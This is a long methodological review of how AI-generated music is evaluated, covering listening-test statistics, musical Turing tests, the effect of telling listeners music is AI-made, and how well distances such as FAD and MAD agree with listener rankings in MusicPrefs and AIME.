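n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True share for A | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
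| 70% | 47 |

If each listener casts ten votes and these have a correlation of 0.2, the 780 votes become nearly 2,200.

Many tests are far smaller. With 120 independent votes, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so A would need at least 59% of the votes for a significant win. If its true share is 55%, A will reach 59% only about one time in five. When it does, the published figure exaggerates A's lead, because any share below 59% would not have been significant.

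### When a test finds no difference

Suppose A gets 62 of the 120 votes, or 52%. This is not significantly different from 50%, but it doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 61%, so A could be clearly worse than B or clearly better. The smaller the test, the more likely it is to find "no significant difference" even when one system is better. Lerch and colleagues criticise researchers for exploiting this, often unintentionally, when they want to show that listeners can't distinguish generated music from human music.

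An equivalence test assumes that the systems differ by enough to matter until the data rule that out. The researchers decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, for example any true share between 45% and 55%. They may claim equivalence only if the 90% interval lies entirely within that range. Here it runs from 44% to 59%, so the test fails. Even if the systems were exactly equal, the researchers would need about 860 independent votes for an 80% chance of passing.

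A Bayesian test instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. If one hypothesis is that the systems are equal and the other is that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the 62 votes favour equality by about 8 to 1. But the second hypothesis predicts the data poorly because it gives so much weight to extreme preferences that nobody expects. Against a true share of exactly 55%, the same votes favour equality by only 1.2 to 1. A Bayes factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they compared equality with.

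The string-quartet comparison shows what such a test can add. It included a Markov model, an older kind of system that chooses each event according to how often it followed the previous one in the training music. This model also repeated whole passages according to a fixed plan. The 41 remaining listeners rated how well 20- to 30-second excerpts fitted the style. Their ratings were about 5.6 times as probable if the Markov model and Music Transformer were equally good as if they differed, which the researchers called moderate evidence for equality. For Music Transformer and MusicVAE on piano pieces, the ratio was only 2.5. A conventional test might have given "not significant" for both results, although the second is much less conclusive.

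The researchers concluded that deep learning had not surpassed older methods at generating music in a given style. This was a useful correction when developers of neural networks mostly compared them with each other. But the researchers had trained their own copy of Music Transformer, and excerpts from Google's version, which had learned from over 10,000 hours of piano recordings, got higher ratings on all six questions in the piano part of the test. The finding of equality therefore applies to particular trained models and is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

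### A protocol for reporting

Modrzejewski and colleagues propose nine things that every report of a listening test should cover:

1. **Sampling.** How the researchers chose the prompts, how many clips each system made per prompt, and whether anyone selected among them. The random seed should be fixed.
2. **Listeners.** How many there were, how the researchers recruited them, how much musical training they had, and whether any were authors. Results for experts and lay listeners should be separate.
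3. **Order.** Each listener should hear the clips in a random order without the systems' names, and no system should come early or late more often than the others.
4. **Repetition.** Each listener should judge several clips per system, and each clip should have several listeners.
5. **Uncertainty.** The report should name the main comparison and give an interval for the difference between the systems, not just the spread of the ratings.
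6. **Dependence.** The analysis should allow for ratings that share a listener or a clip. Disagreement between listeners is a separate finding.
7. **Multiple comparisons.** Researchers should correct for the number of comparisons, or say that they did not.
8. **Playback.** The equipment, loudness matching, sample rate and clip length, and whether the clips are cuts from longer pieces. The report should also say whether each system's output kept its original format.
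9. **Independent checks.** If the developers trained a system to please an automatic judge, they should report listeners' ratings of the same clips alongside the judge's scores.

The seventh item matters because the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and asking three questions per clip, as *SAGE-Music* does, gives 135 possible comparisons. Even if all the systems were equally good, about seven of these would come out significant at the 5% level.

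The fourth item conflicts with the advice of Ens and Pasquier, who would ideally give every clip to only one listener. That works if the only aim is to compare systems, but with a single rating per clip, nobody can tell whether a low score came from a bad clip or from a listener who disliked it. *TASTE* compromised by spreading 120 clips over eight versions of the questionnaire, so that each clip had about three listeners and each listener rated only 15 clips. Three ratings are still too few to score a single clip reliably, so testing whether a metric ranks individual clips correctly requires more listeners per clip.

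## Guessing whether a machine made it, and the effect of being told

Many researchers ask listeners whether a person or a machine made the music, rather than how good it is. They call this a musical Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a questioner exchange written messages with a computer and a person, then say which is which. The test looks simpler than a rating scale because each answer is right or wrong. What listeners believe about who or what made the music can also change how much they like it.

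### How the test works

In one version of the test, listeners hear a single clip and answer "human" or "machine". In another, they hear one clip of each kind and pick the machine's. Guessing gives 50% correct answers in both, if half of the single clips are human and half are generated. The generator passes if listeners do no better than guessing, but a small test can easily produce that result even when listeners hear a difference.

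The share of generated clips that listeners call human needs to be reported with the share of human-made clips they call human. Suppose listeners call 70% of a system's clips human. If they also call 70% of the human-made clips human, they can't tell the two apart. If they call 95% of the human-made clips human, they can tell them apart at least some of the time.

Generated music can also fool listeners while still sounding different from human music. Suppose 80% of listeners take a human clip for AI, but only 25% take the generated clip for AI. If the two clips sounded equally human, listeners would call both AI about equally often. These listeners hear a difference but misjudge which clip is AI.

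### What passing fails to show

Listeners judging a finished piece can't ask it anything they like or follow up on a suspicious answer, as the questioner in Turing's test could. Christopher Ariza's *The Interrogator as Critic* (2009) is the best-known critique of applying the test to music. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meeting 24, Discussion*, lecture notes from 2010 that follow the same argument, calls such comparisons "toy tests" because they cover only a fragment of what people can do. The notes add that every such test up to then had reported a win for the computer. In an early example at a 1992 conference, the composer David Cope had about 2,000 visitors compare Mozart with his program's imitations. Cope said the test had no scientific value, though he thought it showed some stylistic validity.

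Pachet and Roy (2015), in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music*, proposed bringing back the questioning. In their "jazz gig" test, musicians improvise together without seeing each other and afterwards say which of the others were machines. A suspicious drummer could double the tempo or repeat a pattern to see whether the pianist reacts. This tests much more than judging a recording does, but it suits only systems that can play along in real time.

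A listening-only test also rewards imitation. A system that wrote beautiful music in a new style could fail because nobody had heard a person write that way. Loughran and O'Neill (2016), in *Generative Music Evaluation*, ask why a machine's music should be limited to what a human would produce.

Even perfect imitation is weak evidence of quality if the human music is poor. Lerch and colleagues give the example of a model trained on students' work. If listeners can't distinguish its output from the students' own pieces, both may be amateurish. The MIT notes describe an extreme case in which the composer Dave Soldier recorded children aged 2 to 9 playing instruments they did not know how to play. Five musically sophisticated adults tried to tell this from genuine music and were right in 5 of 8 trials. Someone who guessed would do at least that well 36% of the time, so the result doesn't show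 that the adults could tell the difference, even though the children couldn't play their instruments.

The result also depends on whether the listeners know the style. Pachet and Roy argue that music has no equivalent of the common-sense knowledge that Turing could expect any questioner to have.

### A check of style

These objections matter less when imitation is the goal. Lerch and colleagues accept the test as a check that output meets the baseline standard of a particular style, as long as researchers don't take a pass as a sign of aesthetic value. A program that writes Bach chorales for music students to analyse should sound like Bach, so originality would be a fault.

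Such a check needs listeners who know the style, human pieces of the standard the system is meant to reach, and generated pieces that nobody has picked by ear. A system's failure is then more informative than its success. In the study by Fang and colleagues, for example, experts usually picked out the real Bach, which showed that the model still had audible faults. Experts can often say what the faults are, too, so a developer can work on them. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) describes a study in which players of Irish folk music identified generated tunes mainly by excessive repetition, rigid structure, and unusual harmonic or melodic progressions.

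### Can listeners tell?

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired Suno songs that ordinary users had made and posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with songs by independent artists from a collection compiled in 2019, before Suno existed. Each listener judged four pairs in random order. Two pairs combined songs at random, and the other two came from a list of ten pairs whose songs had the same genre and very similar CLAP embeddings.

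A fifth pair, containing the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, served as an attention check. Of 653 people who logged in, 308 completed the test, recognised the Beethoven and knew none of the other songs.

Every pair contained one AI song, but the listeners didn't know this. They could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't say. Only 57% of the answers named a single song. Of those, 53% were right for the random pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing, and 66% were right for the similar pairs. For similar pairs with lyrics, 75% were right.

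Only 34% of all the answers were right, but that is still more than the 20% expected from choosing evenly among the five options. The extra options let people show how unsure they were, which a forced choice would have hidden, but they also make the result hard to compare with other studies.

Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity makes AI songs easier to identify. This is plausible, because a listener comparing two rock songs can concentrate on the voice and the production, while one comparing an electronic track with a rock song may just guess that the electronic one is AI. But the similar and random pairs used different songs, and the random pairs all came from the same five AI songs and five human ones, so a couple of unusually convincing AI songs could explain much of the difference. In the main statistical model, which allows some pairs to be harder than others, the effect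 of similarity was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.10).

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who knew about AI music services. Older listeners did worse. Listeners' comments most often mentioned the vocals and lyrics, and those who commented on vocals, sound or technical aspects were more often right. The test may therefore have measured fidelity more than musicality. It is also weak evidence about the Suno models of late 2026, whose voices may give fewer clues.

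Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, removed vocals and production from the question by using short melodies. One of the researchers, a composer, built a generator from 16 of his own vocal melodies. He then supplied melodies of three kinds: unedited output, output he had revised, and melodies he had written himself. Experts rated 30 candidates, and the researchers chose 18 of similar quality. Seventy-one music students guessed the source of each one, with these results:

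| Actual source | Guessed AI | Guessed collaboration | Guessed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 31.2% | 36.4% | 32.4% |
| Collaboration | 32.4% | 36.6% | 31.0% |
| Human | 24.9% | 29.8% | 45.3% |

The students were right 38% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. They recognised the human melodies somewhat better than chance but could not tell the AI melodies from the collaborations. They also rated the human melodies highest, at an average of 4.25 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for the collaborations and 3.82 for the AI melodies. Listeners can thus prefer music from one source without being able to identify that source reliably, so AI music that nearly passes as human isn't necessarily as good. However, the study used only six melodies of each kind and a single composer, so neither result is strong evidence about AI music in general.

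### The 97% figure

The largest recent test was a survey the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer. In October 2025, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% had failed and "couldn't tell the difference". The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported this under a headline that called AI music "virtually undetectable".

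Deezer's announcement does not explain what counted as failing. If people had to classify all three tracks correctly, guessing would succeed

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

of the time, so 87.5% of people would fail even if they answered by tossing a coin. And someone who judged each track correctly 80% of the time would still fail 49% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is only 0.51. A high failure rate is therefore partly a product of the scoring. The Independent reported instead that 97% had failed to pick the human track. If people had known that exactly one was human, guessing would have succeeded 33% of the time.

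If all 9,000 people had guessed, about 1,125 or 3,000 would have succeeded, depending on which reading is right, but only about 270 (3%) did. That shortfall is too large to be chance, so an inability to tell the difference doesn't explain it.

Many people may have made the same mistake. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. If most listeners took that recording for AI, or one of the AI tracks for a real band, very few would get all three right. Or the survey may have offered a "don't know" answer and counted it as a failure. If only 24% of people gave a definite answer for every track, and all of them guessed, the success rate would be 3%.

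The survey does show that very few people classified these three tracks correctly. It doesn't give the accuracy for each track, and three rock tracks can't represent AI music as a whole. Results for each track, with the exact question and the possible answers, would remove most of the uncertainty. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it promotes its own AI detector and labels the AI tracks it finds.

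### The same music with a different label

Listeners tend to rate music higher when they believe a human made it. In Chang and Jing's study, students gave higher ratings to melodies they believed were human-made, even among the AI-generated melodies. The differences linked to belief were 0.81 to 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, about twice the gap between the average ratings of the human and AI melodies.

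This doesn't show that the belief changed the rating. A student who disliked a melody may have concluded that a machine wrote it. The order of the questions makes it harder to tell, because the students guessed the source of each melody just before rating it and may have wanted their two answers to agree.

Researchers can separate the effect of the label from that of the music by playing everyone the same recording and randomly varying what they tell each listener about its origin. Suppose listeners give a truthfully labeled human piece an average of 4.0 and a truthfully labeled AI piece 3.4. If other listeners are told that a person composed the AI piece and give it 3.8, the label accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point gap and the music for the other 0.2.

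*AI composer bias* (Shank et al., 2023) reports three studies. In the first, participants guessed whether electronic and classical excerpts were composed by AI or a human. They attributed the electronic music to AI more often, and they liked music less if they thought an AI had composed it. In the second, the researchers labeled electronic music as "AI" or "human", and the label made no difference to liking. They suspected this was because electronic music sounds like AI anyway, so they used human-sounding classical excerpts in the third study. Participants liked these less when they were labeled as AI.

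Other experiments have found that the label affects more than liking. Stammer and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ansani and colleagues in which people rated identical piano performances more positively if they believed the performer was human. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, asked whether listeners imagined a story while the music played. Across two studies with 399 participants, people imagined fewer and less engaging stories for music they attributed to a computer. In one study, participants guessed whether a computer had composed each piece, though people had composed all of them. In the other, the researchers assigned the labels, and the same piece prompted fewer stories when it was labeled as AI, whether or not the label was accurate.

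Several studies, however, found no such bias. Pasquier and colleagues (2016) recorded musicians playing string-quartet pieces by humans and by computers, and varied what listeners knew about the composer. Stammer and colleagues report that this knowledge had no significant effect. Zlatkov, Ens and Pasquier (2023) had 163 people judge ten excerpts, half of them computer-composed, and looked for a bias after revealing the sources. Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music* reports that they found none, and that people who knew more about computers were no less biased than others.

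Yet two other studies that told listeners who the composer was did find a bias. *A survey on the uptake of Music AI Software* reports that Moffat and Kelly (2006) found a bias against computer-composed pieces, which was stronger in musicians. Stammer and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tubadji and colleagues in which people rated pieces before and after learning where they came from, and rated the AI pieces less favourably.

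### Why the results differ

Genre probably explains part of the disagreement. Shank and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that an AI label lowers ratings most when it conflicts with how the music sounds. But genre can't explain all of the disagreement, because Pasquier and colleagues found no significant bias with string quartets, which should sound at least as human as other classical music.

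A study's design can also hide an effect or produce one. If people rate a piece, learn who composed it and then rate it again, some will repeat their first answer to be consistent. Others will guess what the researchers are looking for and lower their rating. Randomly assigning listeners to separate groups, each told something different about the composer, avoids both problems, but the groups need to be larger because people use rating scales differently.

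The results also depend on what researchers measure. In the second experiment in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, participants attributed less sensitivity to a composer they knew to be an AI. The groups did not differ on a single question about the emotion they felt, but they did on an eight-item scale. People may enjoy a melody equally under either label but be less willing to imagine that somebody meant something by it if told an AI composed it.

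Listeners' opinions of AI seem to matter as well. Stammer and colleagues played AI-generated clips from Suno and Stable Audio, in 15 subgenres, to 178 people in three groups. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told the third that some pieces were by humans and some by AI, and asked them to guess which each one was. A person's attitude towards AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music, so two studies can get different results because one recruited more people who are enthusiastic about AI. But participants answered the questions about AI after listening, and hearing 18 AI pieces may have influenced their attitudes.

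None of the three groups in that experiment is a neutral baseline. The soundtrack label could raise ratings, since it suggests that a professional composer and a film studio approved the music. The group that had to guess may have become more critical because it was looking for signs of a machine. A fourth group given no information about the source would have helped separate these influences from the effect of the AI label.

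Group size also matters. With about 59 people per group, as here, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference is at least half the standard deviation of listeners' averages. If the true effect of a label is smaller, we would expect a mixture of positive and null results.

### What to tell listeners

Researchers who want to know which system makes better music should not tell listeners where individual clips came from. This is most important when the test includes human recordings, because truthful labels could lower the ratings of the generated clips but not the human ones. If the researchers have to mention AI, for example when they ask for consent, they should give every listener the same neutral sentence, such as "some of these clips may be computer-generated". Even putting the same AI label on every clip may not affect all systems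 equally. If Shank and colleagues are right, the label lowers ratings more for a system that sounds human than for one that sounds like a machine.

Listeners will guess anyway whether a machine made the music. Researchers can ask for these guesses, but only after the last rating, because looking for signs of AI may change how people listen. The question should let listeners say that they had not thought about it.

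Discarding the ratings of people who guessed correctly would be a mistake. Suppose half of a system's clips are convincing and average 4, while the other half have obvious glitches and average 2, giving an overall average of 3. If listeners recognise all the glitchy clips as AI and researchers remove those ratings, the average rises to 4, although the system is no better. Adjusting the ratings statistically for each listener's guess causes a similar problem, because bad clips lead to both low ratings and correct guesses. Researchers can report how ratings differ between people who guessed AI and people who guessed human, but the main comparison should include everyone.

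A company that wants to know how the public will receive its music should tell test participants the source. In the Deezer survey, 80% of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40% of streaming users said that they would skip such music without listening, which an unlabelled test can't predict. To measure how much of the response is due to the label, researchers can assign "AI", "human" or no label to the same clips at random and tell participants the truth at the end. They should also record people's attitudes towards AI some days before the test, so that the music can't affect the answers.

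## How far automatic distances agree with listeners

A distance between collections can replace a listening test only if it ranks systems roughly as listeners do. *Fréchet Audio Distance* reports a correlation of 0.52 with listeners in the original test of FAD, but that test used human-made music that had been artificially damaged. Later studies of generated music have found results ranging from a correlation of 0.85 to a correlation in the wrong direction. Much of that variation seems to depend on the researchers' choice of systems, encoders and reference sets.

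### Two early tests

*Evaluating generative audio systems and their metrics* (Vinay and Lerch, 2022) compared three neural synthesisers, NSynth, DDSP and DiffWave, on single four-second notes. Each system generated copies of notes from a test collection, and listeners graded the copies alongside the originals in a variant of MUSHRA. Only 24 of the 77 participants gave usable answers, and their average scores were about 53 out of 100 for DDSP and DiffWave and 29 for NSynth.

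DiffWave had the worst FAD, 7.9, compared with 4.1 for NSynth and 1.2 for DDSP. The deliberately poor anchor, with everything above 1 kHz removed and only 8 bits per sample, had an FAD of 1.5, although listeners rated it about the same as DiffWave. DDSP came first on seven of the study's eight metrics, but listeners had no clear favourite between DDSP and DiffWave. The study covered only three systems and used single notes, which have no melody or form, so it is weak evidence about music as such. But it did show that FAD could be badly wrong about sound quality, which it was supposed to measure well.

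Gui and colleagues tested FAD on actual music a year later, scoring each excerpt separately. Ten people at Microsoft rated 300 ten-second excerpts from 1 to 5 for acoustic quality (noise and artefacts) and musical quality (composition and performance). The excerpts came from FMA-Pop, MusicCaps and the generators Mubert, MusicLM and MusicGen. Gui and colleagues correlated FAD scores with ratings within each source, so differences between sources could not inflate the correlations.

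FAD with a CLAP encoder agreed best with both kinds of rating. With VGGish, the usual choice at the time, FAD did not correlate well with either. Using the studio recordings in MusCC as the reference instead of MusicCaps improved agreement on musical quality, especially with CLAP. However, four of the five sources supplied only 50 excerpts each. With 50 points, two unrelated sets of scores can easily correlate at 0.2 by chance, so small differences between encoders mean little.

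### MusicPrefs

Huang and colleagues collected MusicPrefs to find out which distance ranks text-to-music systems as people do. They used seven open systems: three sizes of MusicGen, Stable Audio Open, MusicLDM, AudioLDM 2 and Riffusion. The prompts were MusicCaps descriptions that ChatGPT had rewritten, excluding any that mentioned vocals. There were 120 pairs of clips for each of the 21 pairings of systems, or 2,520 in total.

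The nine annotators were recruited through a forum for Mechanical Turk workers. They didn't see the prompts, because distances such as FAD don't use them. For each pair of clips, they chose which had higher fidelity and which was more musical, with ties allowed on either question. The two answers matched for 61% of the pairs. The instructions described musicality as how "conventionally musical" a recording is. That wording should favour metrics that measure distance from human-made music, since annotators were judging resemblance to ordinary music rather than enjoyment.

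Huang and colleagues pooled the two kinds of answer and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the resulting strengths and the rank of each system, with FMA-Pop as the reference set for the distances:

| System | Strength | Listeners | FAD, VGGish | FAD, CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 24.2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| MusicGen Medium | 17.3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen Small | 14.1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
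| MusicLDM | 12.2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 11.4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 10.8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion | 10.0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

FAD with VGGish orders 12 of the 21 pairs of systems as listeners do and 9 in the opposite order, so its Kendall correlation is (12 − 9)/21 = 0.14. FAD with CLAP also gets 12 right. MAD gets 17 right and 4 wrong, for a correlation of (17 − 4)/21 = 0.62. Huang and colleagues call this correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07. With seven systems, a metric has to order at least 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to be significant at the usual 5% level.

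All nine of FAD's errors with VGGish came from ranking the three MusicGen models below MusicLDM, Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2, when listeners preferred the MusicGen models. All four of MAD's errors involve Stable Audio Open, which it ranked first and listeners ranked fifth. MAD's lead therefore comes almost entirely from ranking the MusicGen models above MusicLDM and AudioLDM 2. Three sizes of one model are hardly independent tests, so the 21 pairs make the evidence look stronger than it is. The four best FAD scores are also very close, between 5.54 and 5.65.

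The annotators' rankings for fidelity and musicality differ, so no metric could have matched both. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is only 0.52. MAD has a correlation of 0.52 with the fidelity ranking and 0.43 with the musicality ranking, while FAD with VGGish has correlations of −0.14 and 0.14.

### AIME

FAD did much better on AIME, a larger collection. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) had 12 systems generate 500 clips each. Every prompt consisted of three genre, instrument or mood tags from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of 55,000 human-made tracks that also supplied tracks for the comparison.

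More than 2,500 people answered 15,600 questions through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services. For half of the questions, they chose which of two clips they preferred, and for the other half, which clip the tags described better. They could not choose a tie. All clips were instrumental and ten seconds long. When a system produced a longer track, Grötschla and colleagues used only the ten seconds with the most energy.

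FAD with a version of LAION's CLAP trained on more music agreed best with people's preferences. The published scores make it possible to recalculate the rank correlations and see how much they depend on Suno and Udio, the services behind the three systems that listeners liked best. These are Spearman correlations, with the sign flipped so that 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Encoder used for FAD | All 12 systems | Without Suno and Udio |
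|---|---|---|
| CLAP, music version | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| CLAP, general version | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| PANNs | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| EnCodec | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VGGish | 0.48 | 0.50 |

PANNs ranked the two Suno models and Udio first, second and third, as listeners did, but its ranking of the other nine systems was unrelated to theirs. Someone who saw only the overall figure of 0.57 would think PANNs moderately useful for comparing any two systems. VGGish and EnCodec agree with listeners no less when Suno and Udio are left out, because they had not ranked the Suno models near the top. VGGish ranked Suno v3.5, the listeners' favourite, seventh.

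The figure of 0.69 is sensitive to which systems are included. The two versions of Stable Audio in the study are also commercial, and without them the correlation for the music version of CLAP rises to 0.88, though only seven systems remain. Distances computed with that encoder ranked every MusicGen model above both versions of Stable Audio, whereas listeners preferred Stable Audio 2 to every MusicGen model.

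*Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) uses FAD with the music version of CLAP for automatic evaluation, citing its agreement with human preferences. Like AIME, the challenge uses ten-second clips. But its entrants all train from scratch on the same data, so their systems may well be closer in quality than AIME's 12. The correlation without Suno and Udio is therefore probably the better guide to how well FAD will rank them.

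Scores from the music-trained versions of CLAP correlated best with people's answers to the questions about tags. In MusicPrefs, the CLAP score had a correlation of only 0.10 with the votes, which Huang and colleagues expected because the annotators had not seen the prompts.

### Better than the reference

Listeners preferred both Suno models and Udio to the human-made tracks from MTG-Jamendo. The published table leaves out the human tracks' score, but Bradley–Terry scores on a logarithmic scale usually add up to zero, which would make the missing score about 0.50. On that assumption, Suno v3.5 would win about 66% of comparisons against the human tracks, and Udio about 52%.

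Once a system is better than the reference set, further improvement can increase its distance from that set. The poor recordings in MusicCaps cause the same problem. Suppose quality were a single number, with the reference set averaging 5, system A 4.5 and system B 6.5, all with the same spread. FAD would be 0.5² = 0.25 for A and 1.5² = 2.25 for B. The metric would rank the worse system first, and a developer who trained B to lower its FAD would make its music worse.

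Something like this may already be happening in AIME. With the music version of CLAP, Suno v3.5 had an FAD of 0.237, worse than Suno v3 (0.203) and about the same as MusicGen Large (0.240). Yet the listeners' scores imply that Suno v3.5 would beat MusicGen Large three times out of four. This isn't proof, because with PANNs, Suno v3.5 was the closest to the human tracks by a wide margin.

A reference set of better music would postpone the problem. MTG-Jamendo contains music that artists released under Creative Commons licences, not a selection of hits, and loud ten-second excerpts without vocals are a poor sample of what human musicians can do. So the result doesn't mean that people prefer Suno to human music in general. But Gui and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing in 2023, when Mubert's excerpts got a higher median rating for acoustic quality than those from FMA-Pop, the reference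 set they recommended.

### Why the two studies disagree

FAD hardly agrees with listeners in MusicPrefs but agrees quite well in AIME. Part of the difference is the encoder, since MusicPrefs did not test the version of CLAP that did best in AIME. But the choice of encoder can't explain the gaps for the general version of CLAP and VGGish, which both studies used. Converted to Spearman, the correlations in MusicPrefs are 0.21 for CLAP and 0.04 for VGGish, compared with 0.79 and 0.48 in AIME.

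The reference sets may explain some of these differences. In AIME, the prompts came from the tags of the reference collection, so a system that followed them well would produce a mix of genres and instruments similar to the collection's. In MusicPrefs, the prompts came from MusicCaps and the reference set was FMA-Pop. Even a perfect system would have been some distance from that reference, because the prompts asked for different music.

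The systems in AIME also differed far more in quality than those in MusicPrefs. According to the listeners' scores, AIME's best system would beat its worst 93% of the time, compared with 71% in MusicPrefs, where MusicLDM would beat AudioLDM 2 53% of the time. When the differences are that small, a metric has to be very precise to rank the systems correctly.

Statisticians call this range restriction. If a metric has a correlation of r across a wide range of quality, and u is the spread of the narrower group divided by that of the wider one, then the correlation to expect in the narrower group is

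r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

The logarithms of the listeners' strengths have a standard deviation of about 0.73 in AIME and 0.31 in MusicPrefs, so u is about 0.43. With that value, the formula predicts that a correlation of 0.79 would shrink to 0.48, and one of 0.48 to 0.23. The formula assumes a linear relation and is only a rough guide for ranks. When Suno and Udio are removed from AIME, it predicts a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, but the actual figure is 0.69. Still, it suggests that the narrower range of strengths in MusicPrefs accounts for roughly half of the gap between the studies. Chance could easily account for the rest, since MusicPrefs has only seven systems.

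The two groups of listeners also disagreed with each other. Of the five systems that appear in both studies, both groups liked MusicGen Large best. But Riffusion came last in MusicPrefs, whereas in AIME it was level with the two smaller MusicGen models and ahead of AudioLDM 2. Most versions of FAD ranked Riffusion last in both studies, which matched the listeners in MusicPrefs but not those in AIME. People may forgive Riffusion's sound more readily when they choose the clip they prefer than when they have to judge fidelity, or the difference may come from the prompts.

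### The encoder matters more than the formula

AIME kept the formula fixed, and changing the encoder moved the correlation from 0.48 to 0.85. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) varied both the encoder and the formula, but used compressed recordings instead of generated music. It took an existing MUSHRA test in which 66 listeners had rated 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixtures of the two at low bit rates, and measured the distance between each compressed excerpt and its original.

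FAD with the music version of CLAP again did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. The kernel distance behind KAD reached 0.80 with the same encoder. With Microsoft's CLAP, the correlations were only 0.52 for FAD and 0.47 for the kernel distance. Across all 11 encoders, switching the formula never changed the correlation by more than 0.11, and FAD was nearly always ahead. Chung and colleagues had found that KAD did better for sound effects. Neither result settles which formula is better for generated music, but both indicate that the choice matters less than the formulas' advocates suggest.

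The high correlations also show what a good encoder can do under ideal conditions. Biswas and Villemoes had an exact original for every excerpt, so the choice of reference set could not affect the results, and they only had to measure damage to the sound. Someone evaluating a text-to-music system has no exact original and has to measure more than damage.

*From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared MAD and KAD on five newer systems, using MusicCaps as the human reference. MAD put MusicGen closest to the human recordings (2.45), followed by JASCO (3.89). KAD reversed their order, with JASCO at 5.51 and MusicGen at 7.65. The two distances probably used different encoders as well as different formulas, so the formulas may not explain the reversal. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite the study as finding inconsistencies between such metrics and human ratings,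 but no listeners rated these five systems. The systems' quality scores came from an automatic model, Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics. The study therefore shows that the two distances can disagree, but it doesn't show which agrees better with listeners.

### What a weak correlation can mean

A correlation of 0.14 may mean that a metric measures the wrong thing, but not necessarily. Listeners may be responding to something the encoder discards, a problem that more clips and votes won't fix. In *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), for example, the speech recogniser Whisper captured the order of events but missed damage to the signal.

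A good metric can appear to agree poorly with listeners if the test has too few systems. Suppose a metric orders any two systems correctly 80% of the time, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.6. In a test with seven systems, its measured correlation could easily be 0.3 or 0.9. A comparison between two metrics on the same seven systems is hardly more reliable. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, MAD has been validated on only one collection of preferences. Its makers did not test it on AIME, and Grötschla and colleagues did not test their favourite version of FAD on MusicPrefs. Both collections are public, so anyone could run these missing tests without recruiting listeners.

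The metric's own scores can be unreliable too. In *MuQ-Eval*, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) computed FAD with VGGish for 31 systems from the MusicEval collection. The raw correlation between FAD and experts' ratings was 0.295, so systems further from the reference tended to get better ratings. But each test set had only about 385 clips, or 12 per system. A ten-second clip gives about ten VGGish windows, so each system had only about 120 embeddings for estimating how 128 numbers vary together. The bias from small samples could easily have been larger than the real differences between systems.

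Noise in the listeners' ratings has a similar effect, which the attenuation formula describes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_metric × R_listeners)

Each R is a reliability, the expected correlation between two independent repetitions of the same measurement. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the metric and 0.7 for the listeners, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.63 = 0.64. The formula assumes that the errors are random and independent of each other.

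Single votes on music are very noisy. In AIME, each pair of clips got one vote on preference and one on the tags. Kim and colleagues trained their automatic judge mostly on AIME votes, but it still predicted only 67% of the AIME votes they held out. If two people choose the same clip 70% of the time, and the first and second clips are chosen equally often, their votes correlate at 0.4. Even a perfect metric would then correlate with one person's votes at only √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

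The agreement between annotators reported for MusicPrefs is less reassuring than it sounds. Two extra annotators voted on 126 of the pairs. After discarding ties, Huang and colleagues found a majority for one clip in 88% of the pairs for musicality and 76% for fidelity. But three votes that aren't ties always produce a majority, so only pairs with exactly two remaining votes could fail to have one. If ties fell at random and every other vote were a coin toss, about 79% of the pairs would still have a majority for musicality and 75% for fidelity.

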